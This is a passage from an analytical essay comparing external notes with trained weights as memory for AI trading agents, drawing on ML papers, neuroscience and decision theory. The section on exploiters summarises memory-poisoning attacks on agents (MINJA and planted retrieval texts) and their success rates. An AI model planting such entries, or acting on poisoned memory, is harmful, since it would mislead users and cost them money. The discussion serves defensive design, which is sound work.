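He and colleagues describe grokking as the gradual integration of memorised facts into a path of reasoning that the network has already built for other facts. When they supplied examples that used the sparsely covered facts in both positions, the network reached the same result in about 300,000 steps instead of about a million. So integration seems to happen fact by fact, and a developer who trains a well-integrated model on "the user sold her car" can't assume that the model will integrate this fact too.

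A good test score does not prove integration either. When He and colleagues supplied extra examples for the second position only, the network again did well on new combinations of the original facts, but it reached its answers differently. It later memorised the 2,000 new facts but could not reason from them.

### Advice from a trained module

Xu and colleagues cite *ParamMem* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) as their most direct evidence that agents do better when they store experience in weights. The main experiments in *ParamMem* instead test whether a trained module helps an agent that already keeps notes.

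The agent, whose weights stay frozen, gets several attempts at each problem. After a failure, it writes a note on what went wrong and reads the note before it tries again. Yao and colleagues found that such notes tend to be repetitive. They therefore fine-tuned a separate model on examples, mostly written by GPT-4o-mini, of mistakes people might make on each kind of problem. Before each attempt, this model generates a fresh list of likely mistakes, which the agent reads along with its own notes.

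With Llama 3.1 8B as the agent, the percentages of problems solved were:

| What the agent could use | Programming (HumanEval) | Maths (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 59.2 | 48.2 |
| Its own notes | 76.2 | 59.0 |
| Its own notes, with varied prompts and retrieved solutions to similar problems | 79.6 | 73.0 |
| Its own notes and the trained module | 82.9 | 68.0 |

The trained module helped more than retrieved solutions in programming, but less in maths. The highest maths score, 75.5%, came from an agent with all of these aids. Some of the module's advantage may come from knowledge already in GPT-4o-mini. When Llama 3.1 8B generated the training examples itself, the programming score was 78.1%, slightly below the score with retrieved solutions. The module still scored higher on questions that combined several documents.

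Yao and colleagues credit the improvement to more varied advice, which gives the agent more ideas about what it might have done wrong. That is a good reason to use a trained module, but it is different from the claim that a belief becomes more coherent once it is in the weights. The advice also reaches the agent as text in its context, as a note would. Training a module does not always help. Another module in the comparison, which its developers had trained to give accurate advice, lowered the score on a second programming test from 47.6% to 42.8%.

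### Two learning systems in the brain

Xu and colleagues also draw on complementary learning systems theory, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly set out in 1995. In this theory, the brain learns in two ways. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores particular experiences quickly and keeps similar ones apart. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly and stores memories that overlap, so it can pick up what many experiences have in common and apply this to new ones. According to *Theta mediated dynamics of human hippocampal-neocortical learning systems in memory formation*, the theory holds that the hippocampus trains the neocortex during sleep and other rest.

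Artificial networks suggest why a brain might need both. As *A complementary systems account of word learning* explains, a network that learns by gradually changing its connections can generalise to new items. But it needs many repetitions to learn something new, interleaved with further training on the old material. If the training switches abruptly to new material, the network can lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic interference.

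Fast learning in the neocortex could also spread a fact too widely. *Neural Population Dynamics and Cognitive Function* gives the example of someone who learns something new about their own dog and would not want to link it to all dogs. Similarly, if a developer trains a model that serves many users on the fact that one user sold her car, the model might start to assume that other users have no car.

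The theory supports the design that Xu and colleagues recommend, in which a system keeps its notes and later trains on some of them, but it does not support replacing the notes. It explains why a brain should not put every new fact straight into its slow system. For example, someone who sells her car in the morning can decline to buy tyres that afternoon, before a night's sleep could consolidate the memory.

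The theory also allows some beliefs to stay where they were first stored. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* describes a model in which some memories depend on the hippocampus for life, while those that fit what a person already knows can move to the neocortex quickly. If language models are similar, a developer could most easily train in facts that resemble those already in the weights, and an unusual fact about one user might be better left in the notes.

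The comparison with a notebook is also loose, because the hippocampus is itself a network that learns by changing its connections. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* mentions recent research suggesting that the hippocampus is capable of some abstraction. Having both a hippocampus and a neocortex does not make people coherent, since the people who priced one bet above another and then chose the lower-priced one had both.

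### A trained memory beside a frozen model

A developer can train a separate model to hold the new facts and leave the main model frozen. Quek, Lee and colleagues (2026) do this in *MEMO* with books, film scripts and other documents. A language model first turns the documents into questions and answers. Some questions combine facts from several documents, and others describe a person or thing and ask for its name, to counter the reversal curse. The developer then trains a memory model on these questions and answers. When a user asks a complicated question, the main model breaks it into simpler ones, sends them to the memory model, and reasons from the replies.

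With Gemini 3 Flash as the main model, this system's trained memory answered 53.6% of questions about books and film scripts correctly. The best retrieval system, which could miss relevant documents, answered 26.6%. The main model answered 60.4% when it had the right documents in its context, so a perfect search would have beaten the trained memory. On another test, with an older main model, one of the retrieval systems did slightly better than the trained memory, at 56.1% against 54.2%.

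Irrelevant documents hurt the trained memory less than they hurt retrieval. When Quek and colleagues doubled the number of documents by adding irrelevant ones, the two retrieval systems they tested lost between 5 and 6 percentage points, while the trained memory lost less than 2 points on one dataset and nothing on the other. This would be useful to a trader with months of notes. Part of the trained memory's overall advantage may come from letting the main model send follow-up questions, which a retrieval system could also allow.

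This system stores new facts in some of its weights, but the main model, which makes the decisions, is frozen. The main model still gets the information it needs as text in its context, so for that model the trained memory works like a notebook that can answer questions. Whether the system "learned" the facts depends on which part one asks about.

ResMem, by Han, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Lookups to Lessons*, mixes the two models' outputs more closely. A trained memory adds a correction, s, to the score z that the frozen model gives each possible token, so the final scores are

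z + γs

where γ sets how much the correction counts. For training, Han and colleagues gave the frozen model passages retrieved from Wikipedia and saved its predictions. They then trained the memory so that the corrected scores came close to those predictions when the passages were absent. The memory therefore learns what the passages would have changed.

With Mistral 7B as the frozen model, the memory corrected 704 wrong answers and made 381 right ones wrong, out of 38,627 questions. A standard score for overlap with the correct answer rose from 32.8% to 34.5%. The improvement is small, but the system no longer has to search when it answers. Retrieving passages by keyword search when a question was asked made the same model worse on some of the datasets.

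Han and colleagues acknowledge that the new knowledge does not pass through the frozen model's intermediate layers, because the memory acts only on the final scores. A correction that makes "no" more likely when someone offers tyres would not help the model work out that the garage has room for a cargo bicycle. Here, changing the weights has improved the answers without integrating the new knowledge with the old.

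### What it costs to change the weights

The comparison in *MEMO* also shows how long it takes to keep a trained memory up to date. Quek and colleagues split ten long documents into two batches and generated about 640,000 questions and answers from each. Training on one batch took about 24 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors. If the second batch arrives later and the developer retrains on both, the total is 72 hours. With ten batches it would be 1,320 hours, because the developer retrains on all the earlier batches whenever a new one arrives, whereas a trading system can add a note in less than a second.

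Training a separate memory on each batch and then merging their weights takes less compute, 48 hours in total. But after merging, accuracy with Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 53.6% to 34.5%, which was still higher than the retrieval systems' accuracy.

Training only on the new facts takes even less computation but risks forgetting. *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?* traces this problem to the need for a network's connections to be flexible enough to take in new data but stable enough to protect old memories. A language model may lose more than facts, since Quek and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning can weaken its earlier safety training. A developer who trains a model on one user's trades should therefore retest it on everything else that matters.

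Mistakes in the weights are also harder to undo. The software can delete a seller's lie from its notes, but once the developer has trained on the lie, there is no single entry to delete, and it may already have affected other answers. Xu and colleagues recommend recording where every training example came from, saving earlier versions of the weights, and blocking an update if tests show that it has made the model worse or easier to attack. They would leave temporary and personal facts in the record. They would put any lasting changes into adapters, small sets of added weights that the developer can switch off, with separate ones for different users or purposes. This limits the damage, but switching off an adapter removes everything it learned, including what was true.

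### What an exploiter would offer

The theorem is about accuracy over pairs drawn at random, but an exploiter can choose which pairs to offer. In the earlier example, the record has 143 of 190 pairs, and the system is right 90% of the time on average. It is right at most 60% of the time on the other 47 pairs, and an exploiter can offer only those. To be right 90% of the time against such an exploiter, the system needs either a ceiling of 0.9 or a record of all 190 pairs.

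The guarantee for the trained learner also holds only on average. A learner that is right on 90% of pairs may be wrong on the other 19 every time. If the exploiter can question a copy of the model, they can look for those 19 and offer only those. The software cannot easily identify them, but it can check which pairs are missing from the record. It can then ask the user about a missing pair, or refuse to trade until it has an answer. She will miss some good deals, but the exploiter will gain nothing from the gaps in the record.

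Wrong judgments may cost the user money, but they allow a money pump only if they form a circle. Suppose she prefers A to B and B to C, and the record has none of the three pairs. If the model is right about each with probability 0.6, and its errors are independent, its judgments form a circle with probability

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

If the 47 missing pairs are scattered at random, about 16 sets of three goods have no pair in the record, and about four of these will contain a circle. There may be other circles that mix recorded and missing pairs.

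The learner in the theorem considers only rankings, so its judgments contain no circles. It can be wrong about what the user wants, but its mistakes will be consistent with one another. Fine-tuning does not restrict a language model to rankings, so training it on the same comparisons might leave circles in place. A constraint solver like BeliefBank's can remove them without changing the model's weights.

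An exploiter may find it easier to change the record than to search for gaps in it. Xu and colleagues cite an attack called MINJA that got false entries into agents' memories in 98.2% of attempts, and another that needed only five planted texts per question to control 90% of the targeted answers from a store of millions. They also give a simple formula for how the risk builds up. If each message from outside has a probability p of leaving a harmful entry, and nobody detects or deletes such entries, the probability of at least one after m messages is

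1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With p at 1%, it reaches 87% after 200 messages, which a model that bargains every day could receive within a few weeks.

An exploiter who wants to change the weights has to get a false claim into the training data and past any checks the developer applies. That is usually harder than getting it into the notes, unless the developer trains on the notes without filtering them.

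## Whether coherent behaviour already implies coherent beliefs

Suppose the record and the program that enforces it work perfectly, so nobody can money-pump the trading system. One could conclude that the model itself never had to be coherent. But one could also say that the system has coherent preferences and beliefs, and keeps some of them in that record.

### A policy or a preference

Thornley proposed a rule that bars an agent from choosing anything it likes less than an option it has passed up. Soon afterwards, a commenter made the second suggestion, distinguishing how an agent represents its preferences from what it appears to be doing. Internally, the agent has a memory and preferences with gaps, but once it has met enough offers, it appears from the outside to have complete preferences and to value equally the options it first chose between arbitrarily.

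An agent can follow the rule without ever looking like this. Suppose the model has a gap between the folding bicycle, A, and the cargo bicycle, B. When offered free swaps, it goes from A to B, back to A, and to B again. The rule allows all three swaps, and an observer would conclude that the model values the bicycles equally. Then someone offers A+, the folding bicycle plus $1, and the model keeps B. The rule allows this too, because the model also has a gap between B and A+, but an agent that valued A and B equally would have switched to A+.

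The commenter may have had a stricter policy in mind, where the agent records each arbitrary choice and repeats it. After enough offers, the agent would have a fixed answer for every pair, but the answers could be circular. With gaps among three bicycles, it might choose B over A, C over B and A over C. Thornley's rule would stop it from paying its way back to A, but its choices would still fit no single ranking unless the software checked each new choice against the old ones before saving it.

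Another commenter asked how adopting a policy of always choosing B over A−, the folding bicycle with a $1 fee, differs from coming to prefer B to A−. Thornley replied that it depends on what "preference" means. If preferring B only means reliably choosing it, there is no difference.

Under the definition used for the trading system, preferring something also requires giving up a small amount for it. Suppose the model gives up A and must then choose between A− and the cargo bicycle (B), which carries a one-cent fee. The rule bars A−, so the system pays the cent and, by this definition, now prefers B to A−. If someone deletes the entry about A, however, the frozen model may again pick either, so the preference belongs to the system with its record rather than to the model alone.

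Thornley also offered a more demanding definition, under which an agent prefers B to A− only if it takes every opportunity to shift probability from A− to B. Suppose the model has given up A and must choose between two lotteries. The first gives B or A− with equal probability, and the second gives B 60% of the time and A− 40%. An agent that preferred B in this sense would always choose the second. If the model has a gap between A and each lottery, the rule lets it choose either, so it can follow the rule without having this preference. Thornley thinks this definition is more relevant to predicting whether agents will maximize expected utility.

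But someone in the same discussion pointed out that an agent that doesn't shift probability this way may be open to money pumps that use lotteries. If the model takes the first lottery, half the time it pays $1 for a bicycle it already had. It could have had the same chance of getting B with a lower chance of paying the fee, for example by keeping A one time in six and otherwise swapping and taking the second lottery. It would then get B with probability 5/6 × 0.6 = 1/2 and pay the fee only a third of the time.

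A developer could reduce this loss by having the system choose whichever lottery has the smaller chance of an outcome the rule would bar. Once it had given up A, the system would then always shift probability from A− to B, as the demanding definition requires. So Thornley's distinction is sound, but a developer who protects the system in this way removes much of the difference, at least for options worse than something the system has passed up.

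Thornley's remaining point holds on either definition. Money pumps might force an agent to fill every gap in its preferences in advance, or only the gaps that come up when offers are arranged like a pump. A system that could trade 20 goods but only ever trades three may leave its preferences open for nearly all of the 190 possible pairs. This matters to Thornley because he hopes to design agents that have no preference about when people shut them down, and that gap is useful only if it stays unfilled.

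The furniture seller can still settle an open gap herself. But when a system settles gaps one at a time, the order of the offers affects how it settles them. Two copies of the same frozen model could end up with opposite policies about bicycles, and an exploiter who controls the order could steer one of them. The first commenter acknowledged this, and expected the agent to look complete only if people couldn't control the order or the agent had already encountered the things they might offer.

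### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that a person's notes can be among their beliefs. They describe two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries, where he writes what he learns. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she thought about it. On their view, information counts as a belief because of the role it plays in guiding action, and it can play that role from outside the body.

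"The Extended Mind" adds a Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, and the paper concludes that his belief differs from Otto's. A frozen model that serves two users is in much the same position. Its weights are the same for both, but if one record lists the user as owning a car and the other doesn't, then on this view the two systems have different beliefs.

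According to Clark and Chalmers, four features make Otto's case a clear one. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook, he can easily get the information in it, he accepts that information automatically, and he consciously endorsed it in the past. They consider the fourth feature debatable.

Software can guarantee the first by putting the record in front of the model before every choice. The second depends on how well the search works. Clark and Chalmers imagine someone whose memory is poorly linked to the rest of her mind. They say she still believes what she can retrieve, but they would hesitate to say so if she had to struggle and got mixed results. A search that misses one relevant note in ten is somewhere between these two cases.

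The third is a risk for a trader, because a model that automatically accepts whatever it reads will also accept what an exploiter has planted. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone had tampered with, and leave the question open.

Weiskopf (2008), in *Patrolling the Mind's Boundaries*, objects that the list leaves out informational integration, which is central to belief. When a person learns one thing, their other beliefs usually change to fit. For example, if you hear that a married couple has separated, you stop assuming that they live at the same address. Weiskopf says that notebooks lack this integration.

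Weiskopf's example is Waldo, who has a milder memory problem than Otto and writes down only some of what he learns. Waldo's notebook gives the museum's address. He later hears that the museum has been demolished, and remembers this without writing it down. If he remembers that the museum café makes good coffee, he will revise that belief, but the same sentence in his notebook would stay unchanged. Otto could even have the address on page 10 of his notebook and the demolition on page 20. Weiskopf concludes that either the entries are not beliefs, or Otto is remarkably irrational. A longer notebook is more useful, but it makes the problem worse because its owner is less likely to remember a related entry.

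The trading system can go wrong in the same way. Suppose its record has directions to the user's bicycle repair shop, and the software adds a note that the shop has moved but leaves the old directions in place. If someone offers a month's parking beside the old site, the search may return the directions, and the model buys the parking. If someone then offers parking beside the new site, the search may return the note, and the model buys that parking too. Each purchase fits the entry the model read, but the user has paid for two spaces and needs only one.

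Weiskopf doesn't think this rules out beliefs in a notebook. Waldo could go through every page whenever he learned something and correct whatever no longer fitted. Weiskopf accepts that this would count, because it matters only that the updates happen, not how, but he doubts that anyone does it. The task is much easier for software. When it writes the note about the shop, it can retrieve every entry that mentions the shop and have the model rewrite those that are now wrong. It may still miss an entry that doesn't mention the shop, such as a plan to collect a lamp on the way there.

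Waldo's notebook is out of date even though his memory is current. A frozen model also has the reverse problem. The trading system can update its notes, but the weights may still contain the old address of a well-known shop, and the model will use that address whenever the search misses the correction.

Facts stored in weights can also fail Weiskopf's test. After Zhong and colleagues edited a model, it could recall nearly all the new facts but could rarely answer questions that depended on them, so by this standard those facts were hardly beliefs either. A set of notes that the software revises properly would qualify better than weights in which a new fact has changed nothing else. The opposing view is therefore right that integration matters, but integration can also happen outside the weights.

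### What success across many goals requires

Another kind of argument infers what a system must contain from what it can do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. This world model is an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

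They assume that there are finitely many states and at least two actions, the agent can get from any state to any other, the probabilities never change, and the agent sees the full state. The agent chooses actions without randomness. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time.

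Under these assumptions, an outsider who knows only how the agent responds to goals can compute an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P at 0.5, δ at 0.1 and goals of up to 101 steps, the estimate is within about 7.5 percentage points.

The method uses either-or goals. Suppose a seller accepts low offers with some fixed probability. The outsider gives the agent the goal of making 100 low offers and having either at most k or more than k of them accepted. The agent has to commit to one of these outcomes with its first action. A competent agent commits to the likelier one, so if the seller accepts 30% of low offers, the agent's choice will switch at about k = 30. By varying k, the outsider can find the probability from the agent's choices.

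Long goals are essential because, as Richens and colleagues also proved, we can't infer anything about the probabilities from an agent's choices, even optimal ones, if it only has to get the next step right.

The theorem concerns competence, and a system can be coherent without being competent. If the trading system refused every offer, nobody could money-pump it, but it would fail to buy a bicycle. But an older theorem, by the statistician Leonard Savage, does start from consistency, showing that an agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if it had probabilities and utilities. Richens and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the agent has learned anything about the world, since it may be possible to fit probabilities and utilities even to an agent that acts at random.

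The theorem by Richens and colleagues also doesn't determine where the world model is located, because the proof treats the agent as a function from histories and goals to actions. If the trading system looks up the seller's acceptance rate in its record, the outsider will still recover that rate. Richens and colleagues also caution that they have shown only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it or knows what it contains. An experimenter could study the model's location by running the method once with the record and once without it. Any part of the recovered model that was less accurate in the second run would have depended on the record.

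Unlike the agent in the theorem, a trading model answers partly at random and can't see everything that matters, such as what a seller is thinking. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to such agents, as long as δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two halves of an either-or goal could reach half the best success rate without its choices revealing a world model.

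In the extension to hidden states, the goals refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes discusses this oddity. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world at all.

### What the memory has to keep apart

When an agent can't see everything, what it does depends on what it remembers. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved a limit on how well an agent can do if its memory treats different pasts as the same. Suppose Peter Voss offers the user another lamp, and the system has to bet on whether it works. The probability that it works is 0.8 if his earlier lamps worked and 0.2 if they were broken. The system sees the same listing in both cases.

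A system whose memory is the same after the good history and the bad one must bet the same way after both. If it always bets that the lamp works, it does as well as possible after the good history. After the bad one, it wins 20% of the time when it could have won 80%, a relative shortfall of 0.75. Its average shortfall over the two histories is 0.375, and betting at random would not reduce it.

In general, suppose the correct bet succeeds with probability at least 1/2 + γ in each case, but is the opposite bet in the two cases. If q is how often the agent's memory merges such a pair on a bet that separates them, its average shortfall is at least

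q × 2γ / (1 + 2γ)

With γ at 0.3 and q at 1, this gives the same 0.375. A frozen model without notes treats any two histories as the same if they lead to the same offer in a new session, so it needs a record or some other memory to do well in such cases.

Nayebi defines memory as any function of the agent's history that its choices depend on, so a set of notes counts as memory, just as a network's internal state does. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) also treats compressed internal states, token histories and external stores as different solutions to the same problem, which is that the current observation doesn't contain enough information.

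Good bets don't always reveal an agent's beliefs. At even odds, an agent that is 60% confident in rain and one that is 90% confident will both bet on rain. Nayebi proved that even if an agent chooses perfectly on every bet of this kind, its choices may not determine its probabilities. To recover them, an observer has to offer the agent repeated choices between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, varying that chance each time. With ten lotteries whose chances are evenly spaced and an agent that never chooses wrongly, the typical error is at most 5 percentage points.

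He also stresses that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. Such theorems are therefore of limited use in the dispute about records, because the opposing side worries about situations that nobody anticipated.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, proved a similar result for agents that don't know which of several worlds they are in. If two worlds require different actions in the same state, a nearly optimal agent's memory on reaching that state must usually differ between them. This again holds for any way of turning the agent's history into a memory. The agent can distinguish the worlds without a full model of either. An observer can reconstruct the effects of actions in each world only if the memory also contains enough to predict the value of actions for a further set of goals that test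 those effects.

In a small simulation that tests this, an agent walks along a corridor to a fork and has to reach either the upper or the lower end. In one version of the world, the up and down controls are swapped, and nobody tells the agent which version it is in. It can find out by trying one of the controls at the fork.

A network without memory reached the correct end 19% of the time. A network that also received its last three steps as input succeeded 88% of the time, and two recurrent networks, which carry a memory in their internal state, succeeded 75% and 78% of the time. Each design had eight training runs, so the differences among the networks with memory are within the noise, but a plain list of recent steps did at least as well as an internal memory.

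The ranking changed when Yamin and colleagues trained a decoder to predict the next position at the fork from each network's internal activity. For the networks with memory, always guessing the most common position was wrong 46% to 48% of the time. The decoder reduced this error rate to 33% for the network with the list, compared with 17% and 28% for the recurrent networks. So the network with the list succeeded at least as often as the recurrent networks, although the decoder could extract less from its internal activity about how the controls worked. All of these networks had trained on the task, unlike a frozen model that gets its first notes about a new user.

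In principle, a record could list the right first action for every goal without containing a world model. Weiskopf notes that most people would not say that a system running on such an enormous table has beliefs. The table would also be impractical because, as Cifuentes points out, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their length. A short list of probabilities and a program that plans with them could replace the table. Together they form a world model, but the list can be in the record and the program can be ordinary software.

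Where to put the model then depends partly on how much storage each option needs. *MemoWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a shared predictive model to shrink an agent's memories, storing only what the model can't reconstruct. The system used 53.9% less storage per experience than the most compact alternative and answered 42.42% of questions correctly on average, slightly more than the best competitor. Stronger models needed less storage per experience. When Zeng and colleagues counted the model's own parameters as storage, the model size that minimised total storage grew with the number of experiences. A system that trades for years may therefore have good reason to move general patterns into its weights, even if notes could hold them.

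### Prices that no trader can exploit

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, comes closest to deriving coherent beliefs from pressure against exploitation. It concerns how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet had time to prove or refute. The paper treats these probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and every day the market sets new prices while a separate process publishes more theorems.

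Each trader is a computer program that must decide on its trades within a time limit that grows only moderately from day to day. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a fixed limit but its possible gains do not. Garrabrant and colleagues call the market a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it. They proved that each price in such a market approaches a fixed value, and that these values obey the rules of probability, provided that the theorems don't contradict one another.

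The reason is similar to an ordinary Dutch book argument, except that a trader can repeat the trade every day. If the prices of a statement and its negation kept adding up to $1.20, a trader could gain without limit by selling both, so such mispricing can last only for a while. Prices also come to reflect patterns before the proofs arrive. If a program can quickly list a series of theorems, the market eventually prices each new one near $1 by the day it is listed, even if its proof will take far longer to find.

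Garrabrant and colleagues also constructed a logical inductor as a fixed program. Each day it takes the published theorems and its own past prices, works out what a growing collection of traders would do, and sets prices at which those traders together can gain almost nothing. It becomes coherent because its record grows, which is a strong theoretical reason to think a frozen model with a growing record could too.

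The case has a weakness. In this market, a price is both a degree of belief and an offer to trade, so pressure on the trades is automatically pressure on the beliefs. In a language model, bets and beliefs can differ, as Pal and colleagues found when models bet against their own stated probabilities. If the checker corrects only the trading system's bets, the theorem gives no reason to expect its other answers to improve.

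The theorem also describes only the limit of unlimited time, with no date by which the prices of any particular statements must be consistent, and the construction needs far too much computation to run in practice. The construction is tested against every trader that can decide quickly enough, whereas the user's system meets only the counterparties who reply to her listings, and few of them will be looking for inconsistencies.
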